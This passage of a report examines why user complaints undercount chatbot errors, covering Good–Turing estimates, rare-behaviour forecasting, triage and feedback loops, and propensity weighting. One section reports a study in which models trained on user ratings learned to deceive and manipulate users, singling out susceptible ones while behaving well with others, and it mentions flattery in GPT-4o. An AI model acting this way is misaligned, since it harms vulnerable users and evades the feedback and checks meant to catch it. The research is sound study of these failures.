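The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an answer from a random sample. If N is the number of questions in the sample and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

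**P(the next question is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / N**

If a developer sorts 1,000 questions about medicines into kinds, and 60 kinds appear only once, the estimate is that about 6% (60/1,000) of future questions about medicines will be of a kind missing from the sample. If the developer removes one of the 1,000 questions at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the other 999 is exactly 6%, because 60 of the questions are the only examples of their kinds. The next question is compared with 1,000 questions instead of 999, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

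The estimate gives the share of questions that belong to unseen kinds, but not the number of those kinds. The 6% could consist of ten fairly common kinds or 10,000 very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the questions. Putting all questions about side effects in one category, for example, would leave fewer kinds that appear only once, which would lower the estimate.

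When applied to users' complaints, the formula estimates the share of future complaints that will be about unseen types, not the share of errors. Suppose a developer has 500 valid complaints, and 80 types of error appear in them exactly once. The formula then estimates that 16% of future complaints will be about unseen types. If the unseen types have a propensity of 0.2% and the familiar ones 1.2%, each complaint about an unseen type represents six times as many errors as one about a familiar type. The unseen types would then account for 53% of all errors. Types that users never report would not be included in the 16%.

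Good–Turing estimation assumes that future questions will come from the same mix as the sample. If a new weight-loss pill goes on sale in April, an estimate from March's questions will be too low. The developer would need a new sample, and the model would already have answered some questions about the pill by the time that sample was collected.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may worry about a particular kind of bad answer without ever having seen the model give one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test whether such an answer will appear when many more people use the model. Their method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one when asked again.

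For each test question, the researchers estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. They can ask the same question many times or, with less computation, read the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer. They then fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities to predict how the maximum will rise as the number of questions grows.

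The line is straight only on an unusual scale. If we write the highest probability as 1 in 10^m, m shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The figures below are invented. The first two rows represent the test, and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of questions | m | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
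| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

Small probabilities also add up. If n questions have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each one once, then

**P(at least one bad answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. A test with 100 of those questions would have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

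Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In their main test, the method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A factor of ten is still a wide margin. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, and real chatbots receive far more questions than that.

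A developer could use the same approach to forecast how often a model will make a particular factual error, such as telling users that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't. But someone has to know the correct answer and write a way to recognise the wrong one, so the method can only estimate the frequency of errors the developer has already thought of. Good–Turing can indicate that unfamiliar kinds of question exist, but not what they are.

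Jones and colleagues assume that users' questions will come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that the pattern among the ten riskiest test questions will continue for much larger numbers of questions. They suggest taking test questions from past use or a small trial, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may try new things as models improve.

### Questions that users don't ask

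Some questions are missing from the logs because users expect a bad answer. Suppose a solicitor asks a chatbot two questions about Scottish commercial leases, gets wrong answers to both and never asks about them again. The solicitor may still use it to write emails, and so looks like a satisfied regular user to the developer. Colleagues who hear the story may never ask it about leases.

When users stop asking questions that a model often gets wrong, its error rate can fall even though the model hasn't improved. Suppose lawyers ask 1,000 legal questions a month and get wrong answers to 40%, while other users ask 9,000 everyday questions and get wrong answers to 5%. The overall error rate is 8.5%. If the lawyers stop asking 900 of their questions, the overall rate falls to 5.4%. Even a perfect review of every conversation would produce this figure, because it would not include the questions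 the lawyers didn't ask.

When people don't ask a question, the only direct harm is that they go without help. The risk comes when a new model gains a better reputation and people start asking again. If the lawyers return with all 1,000 questions and the new model gets 20% of them wrong, half the old error rate, it will make 200 legal errors a month, up from 40 while they were staying away. The developer will also have few recent legal conversations from which to build tests.

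Gostev describes a change like this on Arena, where he says people's prompts have shifted a lot over three years and their expectations have risen. Neither Good–Turing estimation nor the method of Jones and colleagues can predict such a shift from old logs, because both rely on future questions resembling past ones. The developer would have to find out from the solicitor which questions they have stopped asking.

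## How reported errors are chosen, fixed and fed back

A developer that gets more complaints than its staff can investigate has to choose between them, which software companies call triage. Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010) studied triage for ordinary software in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, using bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7 and a survey of 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if the person reporting them had a good reputation, and if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near each other.

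Both findings plausibly carry over to AI models. Staff at an AI company will probably take a trusted tester more seriously than an anonymous thumbs-down, and reasonably so, since many complaints are unfounded. This could help or harm expert queries. A pharmacist who has sent ten correct reports may have the eleventh read immediately, but a patient who spots a wrong dose for the first time has no such record. If reputation depends on how many of a person's earlier reports led to fixes, people who report hard-to-check errors will struggle to build one.

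The errors a team can confirm depend on who is on it. An engineer can confirm alone that some code crashes, but needs a clinician to confirm that a dose is wrong. In the invented example of a model that answers a million questions, users sent 570 reports of everyday errors and 20 of expert errors. Suppose an everyday report takes five minutes to check and an expert one takes two hours. In a 40-hour week, the staff could confirm either 480 everyday errors or all 20 expert ones. If their manager counts confirmed errors, they will check the expert reports last.

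Other lessons from software apply less well to language models. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, then run the program to check the fix. A language model's wrong answer usually doesn't come from a faulty line of code, and retraining the model to correct it may change many other answers.

A developer's record of its own fixes can also be biased. Programmers who fix a bug are supposed to note its number next to the code change, but they often forget. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, compared fixes that had such a note with all fixes in several open-source projects. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, programmers working on Apache, a web server, had left a note for 63% of the minor bugs they fixed but only 15% of the "blockers", which make software unusable.

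They then looked at how this affects BugCache, a program that learns from past fixes where the next bugs will be. Trained on all the noted fixes in one dataset, it caught about 90% of bugs at every level of severity. Trained only on minor bugs, it did better on minor bugs than on severe ones. This bias was deliberately exaggerated, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its usual size. One project, AspectJ, showed no sign of bias, apparently because three people with similar habits had closed 81% of its fixed bugs.

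Bird and colleagues studied only bugs that had been fixed, so their study can't show which reported bugs get fixed. It is relevant to AI because developers can turn past fixes into tests and training examples. If staff save a test case each time they repair a badly formatted table, but not when a clinician corrects a dose, they will test the next model mostly on tables.

### How long expert errors wait

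Suppose that after every million questions, the developer in the invented example counts the reports and halves whichever type of error has more of them. An everyday error still has a 1.2% chance of being reported, and an expert error 0.2%.

| Batch of a million questions | Everyday errors | Everyday reports | Expert errors | Expert reports | Type halved next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47,500 | 570 | 10,000 | 20 | Everyday |
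| 2 | 23,750 | 285 | 10,000 | 20 | Everyday |
| 3 | 11,875 | 143 | 10,000 | 20 | Everyday |
| 4 | 5,938 | 71 | 10,000 | 20 | Everyday |
| 5 | 2,969 | 36 | 10,000 | 20 | Everyday |
| 6 | 1,484 | 18 | 10,000 | 20 | Expert |
| 7 | 1,484 | 18 | 5,000 | 10 | Everyday |
| 8 | 742 | 9 | 5,000 | 10 | Expert |

The loop does correct itself. Everyday errors are six times as likely to be reported, so the developer starts fixing expert errors once they are more than six times as common. After that, the developer alternates between the two types and both keep falling, although expert errors remain three to seven times as common. With so few reports, chance could easily make the switch happen a batch earlier or later.

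The wait results in more errors, however. By the end of the sixth batch, the model has given 60,000 wrong answers to expert queries. A developer who knew the true numbers would have turned to expert queries after the fourth batch. Five fixes would then have left about 8,000 errors per million questions, compared with about 11,500 under the reporting rule.

Triage can make the wait longer. If staff confirm half of the everyday reports but only a tenth of the expert ones, the sixfold difference becomes thirtyfold. Everyday errors would then have to fall below 333 before expert errors came first, which would take eight fixes instead of five.

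### Users who leave

The table assumes that people keep asking expert questions at the same rate, however bad the answers. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what can happen when badly served users leave instead. Their model repeats three steps:

1. Users try the system, and the worse it serves them, the more likely they are to leave.
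2. A fixed number of new users joins each group.
3. The developer retrains the system to minimise the average error among the people now using it.

For each group,

**users next round = users now × share who stay + new users**

A small group contributes little to the average, so retraining favours the large one. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and the system was about equally accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy then led one group to lose slightly more users, and retraining made the difference larger. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from that group and the system served it badly.

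In a simpler example of theirs, half of the users want the system to output −1 and half want +1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number they want, and the chance that they stay is e^(−loss). With equal groups, the output with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1, so about 37% of users stay each round. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the best output moves slightly towards that group's number, which makes its members more likely to stay and the other group's members less likely to.

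By the formula, about 37% of the old gap in numbers remains after each round because 37% of users stay, and the shift in the output adds another 74%. The new gap is therefore about 110% of the old one, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds while it remains small.

This kind of instability can arise only if serving one group better means serving the other sufficiently worse. That trade-off is probably weaker for large language models, since a model can improve on Scottish property law without getting worse at answering cooking questions. But staff time and training budgets are limited, so the groups still compete for fixes. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their ideas in simulations and on a text autocomplete task with paid online workers, but did not study specialists abandoning a chatbot.

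They also propose a remedy, distributionally robust optimisation. The developer minimises the highest average loss for any mix of users reasonably close to the present one, rather than the average loss for the present mix. This gives extra weight to people with high losses, even if the developer doesn't know which groups they belong to. The method is less useful for errors that users miss, because someone who believes a wrong answer will appear to have a low loss. It also can't help a group that has disappeared from the data.

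People may stop using an AI system for reasons other than its errors. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) assumes that patients stay with a diagnostic system if it classifies them correctly, and that loan applicants stay if they get the loan. Chatbot users probably resemble both, since they may leave because of an error they notice or a correct answer they dislike. But they have no reason to leave over a wrong answer if they believe it.

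The developer therefore most needs reports from the users who leave over errors. In the earlier invented example about drug doses, losing all the pharmacists would cut errors by 10% but reports by 89%.

Departures also delay the switch in the table. If the number of expert questions falls by 20% after each batch, expert errors become the most reported in the ninth batch instead of the sixth. By then only about a sixth of the expert questions remain. If the number halves after each batch, it falls as fast as the number of everyday errors, and expert errors never become the most reported. The loop corrects itself only if reports of the neglected errors fall more slowly than reports of the errors the developer is fixing.

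Users who stay may become more trusting, which can have the same effect. By the sixth batch, the everyday error rate has fallen from 5% to about 0.16%, so users might naturally stop checking answers. Suppose they now notice only 5% of expert errors instead of 20%, and their growing confidence leads them to ask four times as many expert questions. The model then makes 40,000 expert errors per batch instead of 10,000, but the developer still expects 20 reports. A well-publicised failure can reverse this for a while, because people who have read about a dangerous dose are likely to check the next one.

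### Decisions that hide their own results

Sometimes the developer's own decisions determine which errors it can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in general terms, using bail as an example. The court finds out whether a defendant comes back for the hearing only if the judge releases them; if the judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. When a program is trained on these records, the training data include outcomes only for people whom judges released.

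Judges may also know things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this case separately and obtains a range of possible results for certain measures of error. Getting a single answer requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed (the positivity condition). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition often fails in practice, for instance because the law makes some offenders ineligible for bail.

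A chatbot that refuses a whole category of questions creates the same gap. If it declines every question about children's doses, the logs contain no evidence of how many it would have answered correctly. The developer might keep the refusal for years after the model has become good enough to answer.

Choosing which complaints to investigate creates another selection bias. Suppose staff investigate the 200 most credible-looking of 1,000 complaints and confirm 160. They then use these 200 cases to train software that sorts future complaints. The software learns to distinguish valid from invalid complaints among those that look credible to staff, but it has no examples of valid complaints that look absurd. A user might report, in poor English and capital letters, that the model had confused two medicines with similar names. If staff have never investigated a complaint like that, the software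 has little basis for rating it highly.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the core difficulty is that a new system must be evaluated with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

### Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, have the same problem, and researchers have studied their feedback loops in detail. If a film service puts thrillers at the top of the screen, people watch more thrillers. The service may then count those views as a preference for thrillers and recommend even more of them.

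Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, with 100 users and a growing catalogue. At each step, every user chose one item based on their fixed tastes and the order of the recommendations. They compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true tastes.

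To measure how alike two users' choices were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, with five in common, would score 5/15, or 33%.

When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to that level. When the researchers retrained them at every step, choices became more alike and stayed that way, but users got no corresponding benefit. The users who got the least value from their choices tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. Users with minority tastes probably lost the most, because the recommenders represented those tastes poorly.

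Chaney and colleagues also warn that data collected under one recommender will favour similar recommenders in later tests. AI developers could have this problem when they test a new model on complaints about an old one. For instance, a new model might do well on OpenAI's test based on flagged ChatGPT conversations only because its weaknesses differ from those of earlier models.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, examined when a loop will push a user's interests to an extreme. In their simplest model, μ is the user's interest in an item, and it changes each time the user sees the item:

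**new μ = (1 + k) × old μ + b**

Suppose b is 0 and μ starts at 1. If k is 0.1, interest rises to about 2.6 after ten viewings and keeps growing. If k is −0.1, it falls to about 0.35 after ten viewings and approaches zero. In general, interest settles if k is between −2 and 0, and grows without limit if k is positive, unless it starts exactly at its balance point.

Real reactions are partly random, so Jiang and colleagues also proved results for a random version of their model. Roughly, if high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest some chance of falling further, μ will eventually move beyond any given limit. It will also stay extreme if each change is limited in size and the average change at both extremes pushes it further out.

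They then simulated five recommenders that each showed a user five items at a time from a set of 100. Four of them quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. Random recommendations also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep recommending some items at random and adding new ones.

A lawyer's willingness to ask a chatbot about leases might behave like μ, rising after good answers and falling after bad ones until the lawyer stops asking. The remedies are harder to transfer to chatbots, because a film service can show a customer an unfamiliar film, but a chatbot can't make anyone ask about leases.

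These recommender results all come from theory and simulation, in which the researchers chose how users would behave. The field evidence that Jiang and colleagues review is mixed. A 2014 study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, found that the films recommended to users and the films they watched became less varied over time. A 2016 study linked online news services to greater political polarisation, but also to more exposure to opposing views. A 2015 study of Facebook found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. The simulations are good evidence that retraining a system on its own data can narrow what it learns, but they give little indication of how often this happens or how much it matters.

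### Models that learn which users to please

Another risk is that language models can adjust their answers to the person who will rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models on ratings from users simulated by other language models, in tasks such as therapy-style conversations and travel bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

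User feedback is unlikely to expose this behaviour, because the people it harms give high ratings. Ordinary spot checks may also miss it, since a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. Testers who never act like susceptible users might not see it however long they looked.

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using a language model to filter out bad examples. Both helped in some tasks but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The users were artificial and the tasks gave models a chance to benefit from manipulation, so we can't infer from the study how common manipulation would be in a commercial product. User ratings may have helped make one such product, GPT-4o, more flattering.

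### Graders that miss the fix

After changing a model, the developer has to find out whether the change worked. Model graders are a cheap way to compare old and new answers, but they may overlook the improvements that depend most on users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this as follows:

1. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a language model insert four different kinds of error, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account.
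2. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash (which had also inserted the errors) and the smaller Qwen3-8B, each revised every faulty answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to correct it and once without.
3. A grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.
4. The same grader then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

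The researchers repeated the last three steps with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public chatbot conversations. The final column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the revision without it did not.

| Source of error and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Grader preferred the only real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
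| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B (a small open model) | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped the models revise their answers, but the grader often didn't prefer the improved versions. In 215 of the real cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem only when it had feedback, and the grader preferred the fixed answer in about 73 of them. A developer that relied on this comparison would have discarded most of these improvements. Liu, Zhang and Choi had earlier found that answers rewritten with user feedback scored worse than answers written from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that result to the reward model used for scoring.

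Their explanation is that models have trouble judging corrections they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash graded revisions by the smaller Qwen model, it chose the real fix 87.7% of the time for errors it had repaired without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to repair. The ability gap between grader and reviser also matters. On inserted errors that Qwen could fix only with feedback, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly about 81% of the time. Graders also seem to favour improvements in style over corrections of content.

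The results for inserted errors are more reliable, although a model that knew the answer wrote the "user" feedback. In the real conversations, people often disagreed with the grader about whether a revision had dealt with the complaint. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors. Some of the "real fixes" that the grader rejected may therefore not have been fixes. The study also revised individual answers without retraining any model, so its implications for training are plausible but untested.

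If the explanation is right, the problem will be worst for corrections that depend on specialist knowledge. A pharmacist might report an error that the model couldn't have found, and the developer might make the right change. But a grader with the same knowledge gap as the model might still score the old answer higher.

### Errors that disappear without a report

Errors with a common cause can disappear together, even if users report only a few of them. When Anthropic fixed the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, the repair also helped programmers who had never noticed a problem. So the halving calculation is often wrong to assume that an error remains until users report its type enough times.

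New models remove unreported errors on a larger scale. When Potts and Sudhof tested newer models on old WildChat prompts, the share of answers with failures fell from 41.7% to below 10%. If users gave no sign of 79% of the old failures, as in the full sample, then about 33% of the original answers contained an unreported failure. Since fewer than 10% of the new answers failed, the newer models must have removed more than two-thirds of those unreported failures. However, AI models identified the failures, and they may have missed the kinds of error that AI models tend to make.

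Better models can also change the halving calculation. Suppose 30% of the expert errors have the same causes as everyday errors and halve along with them. After five fixes, about 7,100 expert errors remain instead of 10,000. They produce only 14 reports, compared with 18 for everyday errors, so expert queries go unaddressed for another round. Almost all the remaining expert errors have no causes in common with everyday errors.

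How far a correction spreads depends on how the developer makes it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training and the test were quite different. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

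The experiment supports the view that good training can correct behaviour nobody complained about. But the most obvious way to use complaints is to train on examples similar to the reported failures, and that resembles the approach that generalised worst in the experiment.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report particular experiments. The two are compatible because some training generalizes widely, even though much of it doesn't.

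Both sources are mainly about conduct, but many expert errors are about facts. A model that becomes more honest may admit uncertainty about a new drug more often, which would prevent some harm, but it will not learn the right dose that way. General improvements in reading and reasoning should help whenever the answer is in a document the model can consult, but less when it depends on a specialist's unwritten experience.

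Many unreported errors disappear anyway. How quickly they do so depends on how much they share with what the developer already trains and tests for, and may have little to do with how many there are or how much harm they cause. If expert complaints fall from 20 to 5, the model may have improved, the experts may have left, or users may have stopped checking. To find out which, the developer has to examine answers that nobody complained about.

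## What reweighting existing feedback can recover

A developer who knows that users report some kinds of error less often than others can correct for this by giving those reports more weight. Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed case as one divided by its propensity. In the invented example of a model that answers a million questions, users report 1.2% of everyday errors and 0.2% of expert errors. One everyday report therefore stands for about 83 errors, and one expert report for 500:

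**570 / 0.012 = 47,500 everyday errors**

**20 / 0.002 = 10,000 expert errors**

Both totals are right, although the developer received only 590 reports for 57,500 errors. If the developer had assumed a 1.2% reporting rate for both kinds of error, it would have estimated about 1,700 expert errors, a sixth of the true number.

### Why the weights work

For each answer, let z be 1 if the answer is an error and 0 if it is correct. Let p be its propensity, and let R be 1 if the developer receives a report and 0 otherwise. The weighted estimate adds up R × z / p over all answers. Since R is 1 with probability p, its average value is p, so for any one answer

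**average of (R × z / p) = p × z / p = z**

Adding this up over all the answers gives the true number of errors. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the developer could repeat the same month many times. The developer has to know p, and p has to be above zero. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the reports don't have to be independent. The proof still holds if one social media post prompts several complaints, provided p includes the effect of such posts.

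If the developer uses the wrong propensity, the estimated number of errors will on average be the true number times the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. Assuming 0.1% for expert errors would double the estimate to 20,000, and assuming 0.4% would halve it to 5,000.

A rough estimate of the propensity can be good enough for setting priorities. The model in the example gets 5% of everyday questions and 20% of expert queries wrong, although the unweighted complaint rates suggested that everyday answers were worse. If the developer had the right propensity for everyday errors, they would correctly conclude that expert answers were worse as long as their estimate for expert errors was below 0.8%, four times the true figure.

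### The uncertainty in 20 reports

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a particular month. If reports are independent, each error adds (1 − p) / p to the variance of the estimate, where p is the probability that the error is reported. This adds about 82 for an everyday error and 499 for an expert one.

By chance, the number of expert reports would typically vary by about 4.5 around its average of 20. Each report counts as 500 errors, so the estimate of expert errors would typically vary by about 2,200. A developer who received exactly 20 reports could say with 95% confidence only that there were between about 6,100 and 15,400 expert errors. For everyday errors, the same calculation gives about 43,600 to 51,400. Expert queries produce 3% of the reports but account for more than half of the variance in the estimated total. These ranges assume that the developer knows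 the propensities exactly.

Statisticians often reduce the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. For ratings, this self-normalised version is

**share of good answers = total weight of thumbs-up / total weight of all ratings**

Suppose a model gives 1,000 good answers, and each has a 1% chance of getting a rating. The developer expects ten thumbs-up but receives 13. The ordinary estimate is then 1,300 good answers out of 1,000, which is impossible. The self-normalised estimate divides by the estimated total number of answers, also 1,300, and gives 100%. It has a small bias but usually varies less. It does not help a developer who has only complaints, because the numerator and denominator would be equal and every model would appear to be wrong all the time.

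Another common remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a trade-off between bias and variance. With a minimum of 1%, each expert report in the example would count as 100 errors instead of 500. The estimate would vary by only about 450, but it would average 2,000 instead of 10,000. Clipping may be sensible when the developer cares about a total made up mostly of common cases, but it removes most of the correction for expert errors.

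### Combining weights with predictions

Doubly robust estimation starts with a prediction for every answer, including those without a rating, and uses the rated answers to correct the total:

**estimate = sum of predictions + sum over rated answers of (actual value − prediction) / p**

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong. Users rate 1% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, and they judge them correctly, so 20 of the 100 rated answers are wrong. A model grader gives every answer a 10% chance of being wrong, which predicts 1,000 errors overall and 10 among the rated answers. The rated answers therefore contain 10 more errors than predicted. Dividing that difference by 0.01, the share of answers rated, adds 1,000 errors to the grader's total and brings the estimate to 2,000.

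| Predicted chance of error | Assumed rating rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (too low) | 1% (correct) | 2,000 |
| 20% (correct) | 2% (too high) | 2,000 |
| 10% (too low) | 2% (too high) | 1,500 |

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, state the general rule that the estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate. But *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) adds the condition that, once the developer has accounted for everything on record, whether an answer gets a rating must be unrelated to how good it is.

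Suppose users now rate 3% of the bad answers and 0.5% of the good ones, which gives the 60 thumbs-down and 40 thumbs-up of the earlier example. The overall rating rate is still 1%, and the grader's average prediction of 20% is still correct. But the estimate is now 6,000 errors, which is three times the true number and no better than the estimate from the raw share of thumbs-down. A grader that recognised every individual error would avoid this problem, but a developer who had one would not need users' ratings.

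### Tests on films, songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues tested weighting on recommender systems. They started with 100,000 film ratings, used a statistical model to fill in the missing ones, and treated the completed set as the truth. They then hid about 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones. A four- or five-star rating was 64 times as likely to stay visible as a one-star rating.

Next, they compared sets of predicted ratings. Two of these sets contained the same number of mistakes and were otherwise perfect. The table shows the average error in stars.

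| Mistake in the predictions | True error | Raw average of visible ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The raw average ranks the two in the wrong order. Confusing a one-star film with a five-star film is a much larger mistake, but the one-star ratings that would have exposed it were nearly all hidden. A developer comparing two chatbots by users' complaints could misrank them in the same way if one made its worst errors on questions where users seldom complain.

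The researchers knew the exact propensities in this test because they had chosen them. When they instead estimated the propensities from random samples of different sizes, the weighted estimates were never less accurate than the raw average, even when the propensity estimates were poor.

They also trained recommenders on real ratings and tested them on randomly chosen items. One dataset contained more than 300,000 ratings that 15,400 listeners had chosen to give on LaunchCast, the internet radio service described earlier. For the other, 290 crowdworkers shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones.

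| Dataset | Average error without weights | Average error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.154 stars | 0.810 stars |
| Coats | 0.920 stars | 0.860 stars |

Weighting reduced the error by 30% for songs but only 7% for coats. The datasets differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the gap is how the researchers obtained the propensities. For songs, they let the propensity depend on the rating itself and estimated it with 5% of the random test ratings (about 2,700). For coats, they relied only on recorded facts, such as the customer's age group and the coat's colour.

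The calculation for songs uses Bayes' rule, and it also works for the earlier chatbot that received 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down on 10,000 answers. Suppose competent reviewers check a random sample of its answers and find that 20% are bad. Then

**P(rated | bad) = P(bad | rated) × P(rated) / P(bad) = 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 3%**

The developer can get the first two numbers from the ratings, but the 20% has to come from the reviewers. Once they have supplied it, the developer knows the overall share of bad answers without using weights. The weights are still useful for training a model on all the ratings, which far outnumber the reviewed answers. Schnabel and colleagues also used them this way.

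One propensity for all bad answers may be too crude, since users notice bad code more often than bad medical advice. Huang and colleagues let the propensity depend on both the item and its rating. Their method worked throughout their simulations, while simpler methods that allowed for only one factor worked well only when that factor was the main cause of the bias. But their method needs much more data, because the developer has to estimate a propensity for every combination of item and rating. If reviewers check 1,000 random answers spread evenly over 200 topics, they see five answers per topic and will find no errors in many topics. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing the estimates.

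Chen, Dong and colleagues' 2020 survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, lists high variance and the need for accurate propensities as the main weaknesses of weighting. Saito (2019) likewise found in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* that results depended heavily on how researchers estimated the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that weighting can help, but not that it will help with whatever propensities a developer has.

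### Adjusting for topic

Post-stratification, which pollsters have long used, corrected the ratings of coding and cooking answers earlier in this report. The analyst averages the ratings in each group, then weights each average by the group's true size. This corrects for differences in rating rates between topics, but not for users who rate the bad answers on a topic more often than the good ones.

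Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to correct for both kinds of imbalance. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, and counted a score of at least 7 as good. By that standard, 62.5% of the answers were good. Their test had four steps:

1. Software grouped 5,000 prompts, each with four answers, into 18 topics.
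2. The researchers simulated users who rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and were up to a certain number of times as likely to rate bad ones.
3. Several statistical models estimated the share of good answers from the simulated ratings.
4. The researchers compared these estimates with the share based on GPT-4's scores.

The most successful model included some information about how users give feedback. It started from the loose assumptions that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones. It made no such assumption about the share of answers that are good. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points.

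| Maximum ratio of rating rates, bad to good | Raw average | Weighted by topic only | With assumptions about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The informed model's estimates were off from the true share by 4 to 13 points throughout. The raw average was off by 2.5 to 43 points (the range of 25 to 43 in the paper's abstract doesn't match its detailed results). At a maximum ratio of 10, the models without the extra knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. But when users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the informed model did worse than the raw average because it corrected for a bias that did not exist.

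According to Morandi and Viswanathan, the other models failed for the same reason that a developer couldn't tell apart the two earlier chatbots with identical ratings. Each topic supplies only two numbers, the number of ratings and the number of thumbs-up, but has three unknowns: the share of answers that are good, how often users rate good answers, and how often they rate bad ones.

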